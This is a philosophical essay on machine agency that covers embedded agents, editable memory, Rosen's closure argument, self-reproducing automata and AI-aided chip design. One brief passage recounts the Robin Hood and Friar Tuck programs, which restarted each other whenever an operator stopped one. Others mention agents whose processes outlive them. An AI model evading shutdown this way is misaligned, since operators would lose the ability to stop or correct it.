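The usual theory treats the agent and its environment as two separate machines that exchange actions and observations. In this theory, nothing in the environment can damage the agent, so the agent is immortal. Orseau and Ring first move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next program and the environment returns the program it will have, which may be different. Even with only this change, no reward-seeking learner can do as well as all the others in every environment. For any such learner, there is an environment that detects it and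 always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. The value of an agent becomes

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

where the sum covers every possible π_t.

- π_t is the content, at time t, of the part of the world that counts as the agent. It includes code and memory.
- π_<t is the sequence of contents before time t, and π_1:t is the sequence up to and including t.
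- ρ(π_t | π_<t) is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π_t, given that sequence.
- u is a number from 0 to 1 for how good the history so far is.
- γ_t is the weight that time t receives. The weights over all times add up to 1.
- V is the expected value of everything from time t onward.

For each thing the agent could become next, we add the weighted value of that moment to the value of what follows, then multiply the sum by the probability. The best agent is the initial program π_1 with the highest V among all programs up to a set length. The limit applies only at the start because the environment may later let the agent grow.

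Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a region of a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. One pattern in the region is the agent's "heart", and u is 1 while it is intact and 0 otherwise. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy it. Suppose, for example, that only two later moments count, each with a weight of one half. An agent that stays where it is has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its heart at each moment, so its value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.72. An agent that dodges has a 90 per cent chance each time, so its value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.855. The agent that dodges is better, even though its code need not contain the aim of protecting the heart.

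The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations. Once somebody has chosen π_1, the probabilities in ρ cover everything, including what the agent "decides". Orseau and Ring therefore write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, exercise "genuine choice".

Calderonio counts the programmers as part of the environment too. Their choice of π_1 therefore also results from the initial conditions of the world. If an agent can't choose because its environment carries out its steps, then people can't choose either, since physical processes carry out the steps in a brain. One could accept that nobody chooses, or say that choosing is something certain physical processes do, but neither view distinguishes programs from people.

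The formula also leaves it unclear where the agent ends. Orseau and Ring point out that after the first step, π_t may be only a window onto the part of the world that u evaluates, and that the window could cover the whole environment. It is similarly unclear where an ordinary computer agent ends when it saves notes on another machine or starts a second process that keeps running after the agent stops.

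An agent that treats its own future versions as part of the environment also has to reason about whether to trust them. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how this can go wrong. In one model based on formal logic, an agent can put off an important task forever because each day it concludes that tomorrow's version will do it.

### Memory that others can edit

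An environment that holds an agent's memory can also change that memory. Orseau and Ring ask in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* whether even an agent with unlimited computing power would notice the change.

An agent can sometimes tell that its memory has been altered. If its rules always make it turn right at a red light, and its memory contains a left turn at one, it can work out that the record is false. But somebody who knows the rules can write a record that fits them. They could let the agent act normally for ten steps, delete the last five, change the last remaining observation, and repeat the process indefinitely. The recorded actions would always be ones the agent would have taken, but it would seem to have existed for less time than it had.

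A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still deceive some agents any number of times. An agent that seeks rewards may eventually settle into predictable behaviour, and the environment can then work out what a convincing record would contain. An agent that seeks only knowledge would be harder to deceive, because it keeps trying actions that the environment can't predict. Orseau and Ring think an environment could alter this agent's memory only a finite number of times without the agent noticing, though they acknowledge a gap in their argument.

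They do prove that editable memory can make a deterministic agent do worse than one that tosses a coin. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the environment resets its memory to the same state after every press that gets no reward. The first two presses get none. From the third press onward, the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed second. A deterministic agent is in the same state before every press after the first, so it keeps pressing the same button and never gets a reward. An agent that tosses a coin gets the reward about half the time.

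Repeatedly loading a snapshot has the same effect on a real program. Flipping a coin might not prevent this, because the program's random numbers often also come from the execution environment, which can replay them.

An agent in this position can still choose sensibly based on what its memory now contains, so it keeps much of its functional agency. People's memories can also be altered. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, for instance, led some adults to remember childhood events that never happened. A person who acts on a false memory is still exercising agency, although we might blame whoever planted the memory.

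The editor of a program, however, can be far more exact. They can make copies, alter each one differently, and apply the alteration that works to the original. They can also run a copy to find out what the original is about to do. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) lists being predicted by other agents among the problems an AI system faces when it is part of the real world.

Changing an agent's goal has a different effect from changing its beliefs. If somebody replaces "follow news about volcanoes" with "follow share prices", the agent will pursue the new goal just as competently and may be unable to tell that it ever had another. It keeps its functional agency, but it now serves the person who changed the goal.

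It is less clear what follows when somebody could edit the memory but doesn't, which is the usual case. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who wants another man, Jones, to do something and can make him do it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so the man never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is fully responsible for what he did. If that is right, an administrator's unused power to edit a program does not turn everything the program does into the administrator's action.

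Philip Pettit, another philosopher, holds that somebody with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes. But only an agent can be unfree in Pettit's sense, because there has to be somebody whose choices the master could overrule. Editable memory therefore seems to count against a program's freedom, and not directly against its being an agent. (Jones, of course, had reasons of his own to begin with, and critics of machine agency deny that a program has any.)

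### Machines that nobody can copy

Computing hardware does not have to allow this kind of control. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, contrasts digital computers with analog ones that would learn to exploit the peculiarities of their own components. Exact copying requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. An analog machine could use much less energy, but its computation would be "mortal", meaning that what it had learned would work only on that device and would be lost with it. A new machine could learn to imitate the old one's outputs, but Hinton compares this to education, which is slow and painful.

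Digital copies can share what they learn much more directly. Suppose two copies of a network both have a certain weight set to 5.0. One trains on medical texts, which raise the weight by 0.4, and the other trains on legal texts, which lower it by 0.2. The average change is +0.1, so both copies now use 5.1. Averaging the changes to every other weight in the same way lets each copy benefit somewhat from texts that only the other has trained on. This works because a given weight has the same effect in both copies, whereas the same setting could have different effects in two analog devices.

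The separation of software from hardware lets people copy and delete a program, but it also lets a group of programs learn in a way that no group of animals can. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. It is an advantage for functional agency to the extent that such agency depends on learning.

Making a machine mortal would not do much to make it an agent. Its owner could no longer restore it from a snapshot, but could still switch it off, choose its inputs and set its goals. An old mechanical thermostat depends on one particular strip of metal, whose exact behaviour no other strip shares, but that does not make the thermostat an agent.

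Kleiner argues that mortality matters for consciousness. He assumes that consciousness is a computation, and that at least one conscious creature can't run programs, which is presumably true of a bat. He reasons that any system that runs a program must be able to carry out the program's basic instructions. The bat can't, so the computation that makes it conscious is not a program. Programs can implement every Turing machine, so this computation is not a Turing computation either. Kleiner concludes that it must be a mortal computation.

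The step about basic instructions is doubtful. An abacus and a computer program can both add two numbers, but no abacus can carry out a processor's instruction set. Kleiner distinguishes a computation from the function it works out, so he could answer that the abacus and the program do different computations with the same result. But then he would be concluding only that a bat's brain does not work the way a processor does. He leaves open whether ordinary programs could realise a mortal computation. He also considers that a mortal computation might just be an ordinary one that no outside programmer fully knows, in which case only ignorance would prevent people from copying it.

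### Chips and free will

Integrated information theory ties both consciousness and free will to the physical structure of a system. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) hold in *Only what exists can cause* that only "intrinsic entities" exist in the full sense, and that only what exists can cause anything. An intrinsic entity is, roughly, a system that affects itself as a whole, beyond the effects its parts have separately.

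If two switches each copy the other's last position, cutting either connection loses something about the pair's behaviour, so the theory counts the pair as integrated. If the second switch copies the first but the first ignores the second, there is no connection to cut in one direction, so the pair has no integration.

Conventional chips contain many feedback loops, but supporters of the theory argue that the circuits break up into small groups with little influence on each other, so no large part of a chip forms a single entity. Running a different program does not rewire the chip. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015) that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. On the theory's account of causes, such a computer would not cause its own decisions either. Its small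 components would do all the causing, whatever program it ran.

The main objection, set out by Adrien Doerig and colleagues in *The unfolding argument* (2019), is that the theory can imply opposite conclusions about two systems that behave identically. Suppose a device has to report whether it has received a 1 in the last hundred steps. One design uses feedback, with a counter that resets to 100 whenever a 1 arrives and otherwise counts down. Another passes the inputs along a row of a hundred cells and checks whether any of them contains a 1. The two designs always give the same answer, but the theory assigns no integration to the second because information in the row moves in only one direction. Any network with feedback can be matched over any limited period by one without feedback, though the replacement may have to be enormous.

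If the network with feedback were a person's brain, the unfolded version would move, speak and plan exactly as that person does, and would claim just as firmly to make its own decisions. No experiment on their behaviour could show that only one of them had free will. Supporters can answer that the theory was never about behaviour, and that each of us knows from our own experience that we exist as a whole. That answer is consistent, but the claim about chips then depends on accepting the theory's starting point.

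Even if the theory is correct, its conclusion about present computers depends on how their chips are wired, regardless of who starts or stops their programs. Tononi and Koch allow that a machine whose circuits were connected more like a brain's could be conscious. Such a machine might run the same program as an ordinary computer and have the same owner, who could switch it off in the same way.

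## Does agency require a system that produces itself?

Jaeger rests much of his case against machine agency on the fact that an organism continues to exist only because it keeps making its own parts. He holds that its goals arise from this activity. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. An agent acts for goals of its own.
2. A system has goals of its own only if it produces itself.
3. An algorithm does not produce itself. People supply its instructions, its targets and the environment in which it runs.
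4. So an algorithm has no goals of its own and is not an agent.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Premise 1 defines "agent" in terms of organismic agency, so someone who means functional agency can accept the whole argument and still call a chess program an agent. Premise 3 is empirical, since an engineer could check it for any given machine, and some future machine might make it false.

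Premise 2 is partly empirical and partly a matter of definition. Biologists have observed in great detail that cells produce themselves. But the claim that only self-production could give a system its own goals is about what it means for a system to have its own goals, so no experiment could confirm it. Jaeger supports the claim by noting that an organism's first goal is to go on existing, and that "nobody told it to do so". This explains how an organism can have a goal that no designer chose, but it doesn't show that self-production is the only way to have one.

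*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) defines natural agency as the ability of a living system to start actions according to its own internal norms. If "living" is part of the definition, no lifeless machine could qualify, however it was organised, and the argument would not need its premises about self-production. The argument is more interesting without "living", because it then depends on those premises.

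Jaeger's account also has to cover goals that have little to do with staying alive. He explains most self-sacrifice by the benefit to an organism's relatives, and treats suicide as a curious exception. But a composer may spend her life writing fugues because a teacher made her love them. Her goal came from someone else and doesn't help her survive, yet it is surely hers. Jaeger could say that it is hers because she is a creature with needs and has adopted it. He would then have to explain how a goal that came from someone else becomes an organism's own, and why nothing similar could happen in a machine.

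Premise 3 also cannot depend simply on where a system's parts came from. A newly divided bacterium gets its genome, ribosomes and membrane from the mother cell. It differs from a program because it then rebuilds all of these parts.

### A cell whose parts make one another

Jaeger's account of self-production draws on Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. They distinguish processes, in which matter and energy change, from constraints, which steer a process without changing in the course of it. Something is a constraint on a process, over a certain length of time, if it meets two conditions:

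- The process goes differently with it than without it.
- Over that length of time, the features that make the difference stay the same.

An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out in its original form. It changes briefly while attached to the reacting molecules, and it falls apart after hours or days, so it counts as a constraint only on the time scale of the whole reaction. Blood vessels also count as constraints, because they direct the flow of oxygen and keep their shape while they do so.

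One constraint depends on another if the second steers a process that makes or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member, each has another member that depends on it, and the set can't be divided into two separate closed sets.

| Constraint | What it does | What makes or maintains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ribosomes | Join amino acids into proteins, including enzymes | They hold together only in a fluid with the right salts, which the membrane keeps in |
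| Enzymes | Turn small molecules into the fats of the membrane | Ribosomes |
| Membrane | Holds salts and nutrients inside the cell | Enzymes |

If the ribosomes stopped working, the enzymes would wear out and nothing would replace them. The membrane would then get no new material, the salts would leak away, and the remaining ribosomes would break down. A real cell has thousands of constraints, and each usually depends on several others.

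The loop needs constraints that work at different speeds. A ribosome takes perhaps a minute to build an enzyme that completes a reaction in milliseconds, so the slower process maintains the faster one. This can't be true at every step of the loop, because each constraint would then have to be slower than itself. Montévil and Mossio conclude that at least one faster process must maintain a slower one.

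A closed system still depends on its surroundings. The cell takes in food and gives off heat, and it may rely on constraints it doesn't help make, such as the wall of the gut it lives in. Not every natural cycle is closed in this sense. In the water cycle, clouds, rain, rivers and sea are stages of one process, which sunlight and the shape of the land control from outside.

A computer's hardware lacks closure. Transistors steer electric current, so they are constraints, but no transistor builds another. The closest the hardware comes to maintaining itself is in main memory, which usually stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second. A refresh circuit rewrites every bit many times a second, before its charge is lost. The circuit maintains the charges without depending on them.

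Software is harder to exclude. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, engineers at Motorola played a prank on Xerox in the 1970s with two programs named Robin Hood and Friar Tuck. Whenever an operator stopped one program, the other detected this and started a new copy of it within milliseconds. Each program directed what the processor did without being changed by it, and each restored the other. They seem to satisfy the definition of closure, with the processor and its power supply as outside constraints, like the wall of the gut.

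Few people would say that Robin Hood had goals of its own. If it had none, then either closure is not enough for such goals, or a system must produce a larger share of what it depends on than these two programs did. The second option requires specifying how large that share must be. Montévil and Mossio do not claim that closure is sufficient for life, and they leave open whether some lifeless systems have closure.

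### Rosen's three maps

Montévil and Mossio developed their account from the work of Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who held that the organisation of living things is non-computable. Rosen asked what distinguishes organisms from other physical systems, whatever their chemistry. He borrowed Aristotle's distinction between a material cause, which is what something is made from, and an efficient cause, which is what makes it. For a wall, these are the bricks and the bricklayer. If a map f turns a into b, written f(a) = b, then a is the material cause of b and f is the efficient cause.

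In physics, if we ask why f holds, the answer is just that it is a law of nature. In an organism, Rosen thought, other parts of the same organism answer the question. He called his models metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R)-systems, and the simplest has three maps:

f(A) = B

Φ(B) = f

β(f) = Φ

The first map, f, is metabolism. It turns food and energy, A, into the cell's chemical products, B, and roughly stands for the cell's enzymes. Enzymes wear out, so a second map, Φ, makes new ones from B. This repair machinery also wears out, so a third map, β, which Rosen called replication, replaces it. Something must then replace β, and something else must replace that. As *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) puts it, either the regress never ends or the network as a whole acts as its own repairer.

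Rosen chose the second option by letting B, which the cell already makes, do the work of β:

B(f) = Φ

Now f makes B, B makes Φ, and Φ makes f. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation and held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way.

A chemical product, B, can serve as a map from a cell's enzymes, f, to its repair map, Φ. Suppose that the cell could have had any of several repair maps, and that each would turn B into a different set of enzymes. Then anyone who knew B and f could work out which repair map the cell has, because only one gives f. If two repair maps gave the same f, the method would fail, which is why Rosen required that the loop close in only one way. Working out what Φ must be is still different from manufacturing it. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) holds that the replication map does not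 follow from the rest of the model, contrary to Rosen's suggestion, and treats it as a postulate about living things.

In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen claimed to prove that no machine can fully simulate a system of this type. According to *Closing the Loop* (2024), he avoided the word "computable" there and wrote "simulable", which he equated with "evaluable by a Turing machine". The proof assumes that any component with two roles in a simulable system can be split into two components with one role each. In the loop, B is both a product and a maker. If we split B, the maker needs its own source, that source needs another, and the regress returns. A Turing machine would never finish, and Rosen counted something as simulable only if the machine halts with an answer.

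### The loop as a program

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, reply that a short program satisfies Rosen's equations. They use the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s and that can compute exactly what Turing machines can. In it, λx.x+1 is the function that adds one to whatever it receives, and two expressions side by side mean that the first acts on the second. Any expression may be a function in one place and an input in another, as B has to be in Rosen's loop. The equations become

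fA = B, ΦB = f, Bf = Φ

If we replace Φ in the second equation by Bf, and then B by fA, we get

((fA)f)(fA) = f

Here f appears on both sides, as though we needed f before we could build it. Let G be the function that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). We want an f that G leaves unchanged. Now define

W = λx.G(xx)

This function takes an input, applies it to itself, and passes the result to G. If we give W to itself as its input, then

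WW = G(WW)

So G leaves WW unchanged, which means WW can serve as f. Then B is fA, and Φ is Bf. The self-reference comes from giving W its own text as input, much as a program that prints its own code works from a description of itself. The definition uses nothing infinite and fits on one line.

A computer that tried to evaluate WW completely would get G(WW), then G(G(WW)), and so on forever, as Mossio and colleagues accept. Rosen's proof might hold if only programs that halt count as computing something, but the theory of computation also covers programs that never halt. An operating system, for instance, runs until somebody switches it off and never produces a final answer. Programmers also define infinite objects in finite texts. A list can be defined as a 1 followed by the same list, and a program can print as many 1s from it as the user asks for.

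Mossio and colleagues imagine a simulation made of three programs, each of which writes the next. They would relax Rosen's equations to make the simulation more realistic. In his last equation, for example, replication uses the enzymes f as its raw material, but in cells enzymes help build nucleic acids without being the material they are made from.

The solution only shows that the equations can be solved, and Mossio and colleagues say that there are unlimited others. In one nearly trivial solution, f, Φ and B are all the same program u, which ignores its input and returns itself. Then fA, ΦB and Bf are also u, so the three equations hold. Rosen would presumably have objected that food, enzymes and repair machinery are different kinds of thing, which this form of the lambda calculus doesn't distinguish. Still, a system can satisfy the equations without resembling anything alive. The equations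 don't prevent a computer from running such a loop, and by themselves they don't explain how a cell could come to have goals.

### Rosen's defenders and critics

Other critics attacked the proof itself. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that Rosen's definition of a machine did not realistically describe the programs that artificial-life researchers write. If so, even a valid proof would not apply to them. A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, answered that their conclusions were wrong and irrelevant.

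Louie and others defended the proof by arguing that the loop is impredicative and that nothing impredicative is computable. A definition is impredicative if it picks something out by referring to a collection that contains it. "The tallest person in the room" is a harmless example. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are circular but not impredicative, and that impredicative systems can be computable anyway. Their example is System F, a formal system that influenced the design of programming languages. It is impredicative, and every program in it halts. Two of Rosen's defenders, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, had used the same argument as Louie in 2006, but in 2008 they wrote that there was no necessary connection between impredicativity and non-computability.

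Rosen's position still has supporters. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that closure has no degrees, so a system has either the whole loop or none of it. It also argues that adding mechanical parts makes a system more complex but never closes the loop, just as a curve made of ever shorter straight pieces can come as close as we like to a smooth one without becoming smooth. Even if closure has no degrees, it doesn't follow that adding parts can never achieve it. A ring of dominoes is also either complete or incomplete, and adding the last domino completes it. The analogy with curves doesn't show whether mechanical parts can complete Rosen's loop, which is the question in dispute.

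Part of the problem may be that the equations leave out time. The loop looks paradoxical if f has to exist before it can help make f. But a cell's present enzymes help make its later ones, and no molecule makes itself. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) argues that time turns such a paradox into a process. A simulation can also run the loop as a process, by computing each new state from the previous one. *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* (Korbak, 2023) makes the related objection that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material, assumptions that the enactivists who cite the argument can't accept.

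*Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) identifies Rosen's central insight as the idea that an organism must make its own catalysts. According to the paper, nobody disputes this, but there is confusion about the logic Rosen used to reach this closure. His corollary that organisms have no simulable models has caused much argument, most of it mathematical and hard to follow. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) reported an implementation of a simple (M,R)-system. This would not persuade someone who thinks that every simulation leaves something out, but it would help to know what this one left out.

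On the evidence so far, Rosen did not establish his computability claim. Mossio and colleagues suspect that life could still be non-computable, because living matter may depend on chaotic processes that a step-by-step simulation does not follow faithfully. They acknowledge that nobody has a formal argument for this. To apply to agency, such an argument would also have to show that agency depends on those processes.

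### Simulating a process and being one

Jaeger's argument depends on a weaker claim than Rosen's. He sees no reason why a computer could not imitate self-production, and cites the work in lambda calculus as evidence that it can. He doubts that any such simulation would be complete, but refers to Rosen and Louie for the mathematics rather than discussing it himself. He relies more on the difference between simulating a process and being one.

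A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated cell doesn't produce fat molecules. Jaeger and colleagues add that the theory of computation began as a description of how a human clerk calculates by following rules. In their view, people who conclude that the brain or the world is a computation because we can simulate it are confusing a model with the thing it represents.

Mossio and colleagues agree with part of this. In a cell, many different components produce other components. When a computer simulates the cell, all of these become data, and only the processor produces anything. In Rosen's terms, the cell's efficient causes have become material causes. No computer built so far produces its own processor by running, so Mossio and colleagues accept that a computer can't itself have the closure it simulates.

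But simulating some processes also carries them out. If one computer simulates another adding 7 and 5, it still computes the sum, 12. A simulated chess player that sends its moves to an opponent is playing chess. Whether a simulation counts as the real thing depends on whether we care about the material result, as with rain, or the pattern of steps, as with sums.

Functional agency seems to be like arithmetic, in that a simulation of it is also an instance of it. Choosing actions that bring about a goal is a pattern of steps, and if the simulation controls a robot arm, the arm really moves. Jaeger defines organismic agency as depending on a system producing its own material parts. Given this definition, he is right that a simulation of it on an ordinary computer would not be an instance of it. But his argument does not show that the simulated organism would be worse at achieving its goals.

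### A pattern that builds its own interpreter

Mossio and colleagues' remark about processors concerns the computers people have built. Von Neumann had already shown that a computing system in a simulated world can build the mechanism that reads its own instructions. He presented the idea in lectures in the late 1940s, and Arthur Burks completed his unfinished manuscript and published it as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

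His world is an endless grid like the Game of Life, except that each cell has 29 possible states and responds to four neighbours instead of eight. Some states carry signals, as wires do, and others combine them. Some signals can turn an empty cell into a working one, so a pattern can send out an arm and build with it. The self-reproducing pattern consists of a constructor, a copier, a control unit and a long tape, which describes the first three. It works as follows:

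1. The constructor reads the tape and builds what it describes in an empty part of the grid, which gives a new constructor, a new copier and a new control unit.
2. The copier duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, without carrying out its instructions.
3. The control unit attaches the new tape to the new machine and starts it.

The machine uses the symbols on its tape twice, first as instructions and then as mere marks to copy, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Cells use DNA in much the same two ways, though von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew DNA's structure. Umberto Pesavento published a working simulation in 1995 that added a few states to von Neumann's design.

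The constructor interprets the tape, which is only a row of symbols without it. The tape also contains the plan for the next constructor, so a change to the plan may produce offspring whose interpreter reads tapes differently from its parent's. An interpreter can therefore be built according to the instructions it interprets, even in a world that follows one fixed rule, which a digital computer can run.

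The grid's rule never changes, but organisms can't change the laws of chemistry either. Jaeger himself describes the organisation of a living cell as basically von Neumann's automaton made compatible with the laws of physics, so his cell differs from von Neumann's pattern in its physics.

Two differences remain. First, the squares of the grid never wear out, so the pattern has no need to maintain itself and only reproduces. Jaeger and colleagues trace all motivation to an organism's fragility, which the pattern lacks. A programmer could add decay, for instance by resetting squares at random, and then only patterns that repaired themselves would last. Second, even with decay, the grid would still exist in the memory of a computer whose chips the pattern did not build.

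### Must an algorithm build its own hardware?

Jaeger concludes from this last difference that an algorithm could escape its limits only by generating its own hardware "according to its own intrinsic goals and specifications". He sees three obstacles. Nobody knows what design would give a machine intrinsic goals. Computers would have to give up the separation of software and hardware while still being able to do many different tasks. They would also need much more flexible materials than engineers have now.

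Some existing hardware meets a small part of this requirement. A field-programmable gate array is a chip whose connections software can change after manufacture. Engineers can set up a simple processor on one part of the array, and a program running on it can then rearrange another part, perhaps into a second processor. The program would then have built its next interpreter out of physical circuits. Jaeger mentions these chips and rightly says that they are nowhere near what he asks for, since software can only rearrange them within limits set by the manufacturer.

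The demand that a system produce itself must mean something like building its own complicated parts from simple materials it takes in, as a cell does. It can't mean making everything it uses, because no organism does that.

It is also unclear why the program in particular has to produce itself. A brain relies on the rest of the body to digest food and make blood, and it is the body as a whole that produces itself. The fair comparison for a body would be a program together with robots, mines, power stations and chip factories that it used to replace every worn-out part, including its processors. Such a system would make premise 3 false. It would still keep software separate from hardware, since any of its processors could run any of its programs. Jaeger would then have to say whether the separation matters in itself, or only because systems that have it usually don't produce themselves.

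The phrase "according to its own intrinsic goals" causes another difficulty, because under premise 2 a system's own goals come from producing itself. If an algorithm needed such goals before its hardware-building counted as self-production, it could never acquire them. A cell did not need goals first either, so the more charitable reading is that the goals and the self-production would have to develop together, as they presumably did when life began.

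Suppose the automated industry existed, and its builders had told it to make as many chairs as possible. It would have to keep itself running to make chairs, so it would pursue its own upkeep as well. On Jaeger's account, upkeep might be the industry's own goal, but making chairs would not be. Yet the industry could pursue both with the same programs, and might drop the upkeep as soon as it interfered with making chairs. In that case, producing itself would not have given it a reason of its own to continue.

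*Integral Biomathics* cites Rosen's warning that any property of an organism can also appear in inanimate systems.

### AI systems and the making of chips

AI systems already help design the chips they run on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes one such contribution, made by a Google DeepMind system of the same name. The system uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on those that score best. People supply the starting program and the test.

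In one case, the program described an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip. AlphaEvolve found that the circuit contained unnecessary bits and rewrote the description without them. Google's chip designers checked the change and planned to use it in a coming TPU. The saving was small, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary design software would have found it independently at a later stage.

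The software that runs on the chips benefited more. AlphaEvolve made one of the core calculations in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster on average, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. So Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models.

Google has also used an older system, AlphaChip, to arrange the large blocks of circuitry in several generations of TPU, though other researchers dispute how much it improves on earlier methods. In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the company's podcast that its models had found ways to make parts of a new chip considerably smaller. He added that human designers could have found the same improvements but might have needed another month. Later in 2025, two of the researchers behind AlphaChip, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, started a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate much more of the design process.

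In these cases, people decided what the chip was for, how much it could cost and how much power it could use. They chose the measure of success, checked the proposals and approved the final design. The design then goes to a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan, which takes a silicon wafer through roughly a thousand steps over about three months. For the finest layers, the manufacturer depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Other people mine and purify the materials, package the finished chips, install them and supply the electricity.

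Computers take part in nearly all of this, for example by controlling the lithography machines and the vehicles that carry wafers around the factory. Industry as a whole may therefore contain a closed loop in Montévil and Mossio's sense, in which chips help make chips. But the loop also depends on hundreds of thousands of workers, and no single program or computer could complete it. A bacterium, by contrast, can assemble a new ribosome in a few minutes with machinery it made itself. If the workers in the chip factories and power stations stopped working, even the most capable AI system would run only until the electricity failed or its parts wore out.

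## Whether designers fix everything a digital system can distinguish

People who build computers decide what the symbols in them stand for. For example, a weather program has a number for air pressure because a programmer created a variable for it and somebody connected a barometer. Several critics conclude that a computer can distinguish only what its designers anticipated, so it can't find out for itself what matters in a situation nobody foresaw.

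### Small worlds and large worlds

The critics' terms go back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Choice | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
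| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

This table describes a small world, a simplified version of a larger one. It leaves out most distinctions, such as whether the gas is about to run out. Savage's theory covers how the cook should choose once the table exists, but not how to draw it up.

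Jaeger applies the idea to algorithms, whose small world consists of their code, their formatted data and the computer they run on. Every problem in it has a definite starting state, a target state and a finite set of possibilities to search. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, so they first have to turn a vague situation into a definite problem. But the person in Savage's example also uses a small world, as does everyone who calculates, so the dispute must be about whether a computer can produce and replace such simplified descriptions.

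Jaeger also holds that nothing in an algorithm's world stays hidden from it, but this isn't true of ordinary programs. An operating system normally prevents a process from reading another's memory, and a web page's contents aren't available to a program until it opens the page.

### New uses for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their argument on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill. A screwdriver affords tightening screws, but someone can also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and a person can crack coconuts on its corners. Set out in steps, the argument is:

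1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and no use follows logically from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper doesn't tell you that it cracks coconuts.
2. A program works by deduction from an ontology, which is a predefined set of objects, properties and relations.
3. So a program can't find a use that its ontology doesn't already contain, at least implicitly.
4. Organisms do find such uses, so some of their behaviour is not computable.

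Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could work out how to crack a coconut on an engine block from three premises: engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and coconuts are breakable. They reply that somebody would have had to supply the premises. They also think generalising from examples doesn't help, because someone who sees many black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black already had the categories "raven" and "black".

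Step 4 is a computability claim, and the earlier steps don't support it. To prove that no program can perform a task, we need an exact definition of it, as we have for the halting problem. If the uses of an engine block don't form a definite set, as Roli and colleagues say, then we lack the definition such a proof needs.

Step 1 also compares the uses only with one another, but they might all follow from the object's shape, weight and hardness. A robot with a good physics simulator could calculate what happens when a coconut hits the corner of the block, even if none of its variables stood for "paperweight" or "nutcracker".

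Simulated agents have used objects in ways their designers did not foresee. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had agents play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for staying hidden or finding the others. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Later the seekers got onto boxes and rode them across the floor to look into the shelters, a move the researchers had not known their simulation allowed.

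Roli and colleagues would presumably answer that the simulator's rules implicitly contained the trick, as they say about Avida, a simulation in which digital "organisms" evolve and can become parasites. But the laws of physics also implicitly contained the coconut trick before anyone tried it. So if people have ever discovered a new use for something, the seekers did too. Still, a simulator contains far fewer possibilities than the physical world, because its programmers leave out whatever they think irrelevant.

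Roli and colleagues extend the argument to robots, which act in the physical world. In their example, a robot has to open coconuts and its only tool is an engine block. By moving at random, it may find that the block is hard and sharp, but it cannot tell that this discovery is progress and that pushing the block to the left is not. If the task requires several steps, nothing improves until the last one, so success is a matter of "blind luck".

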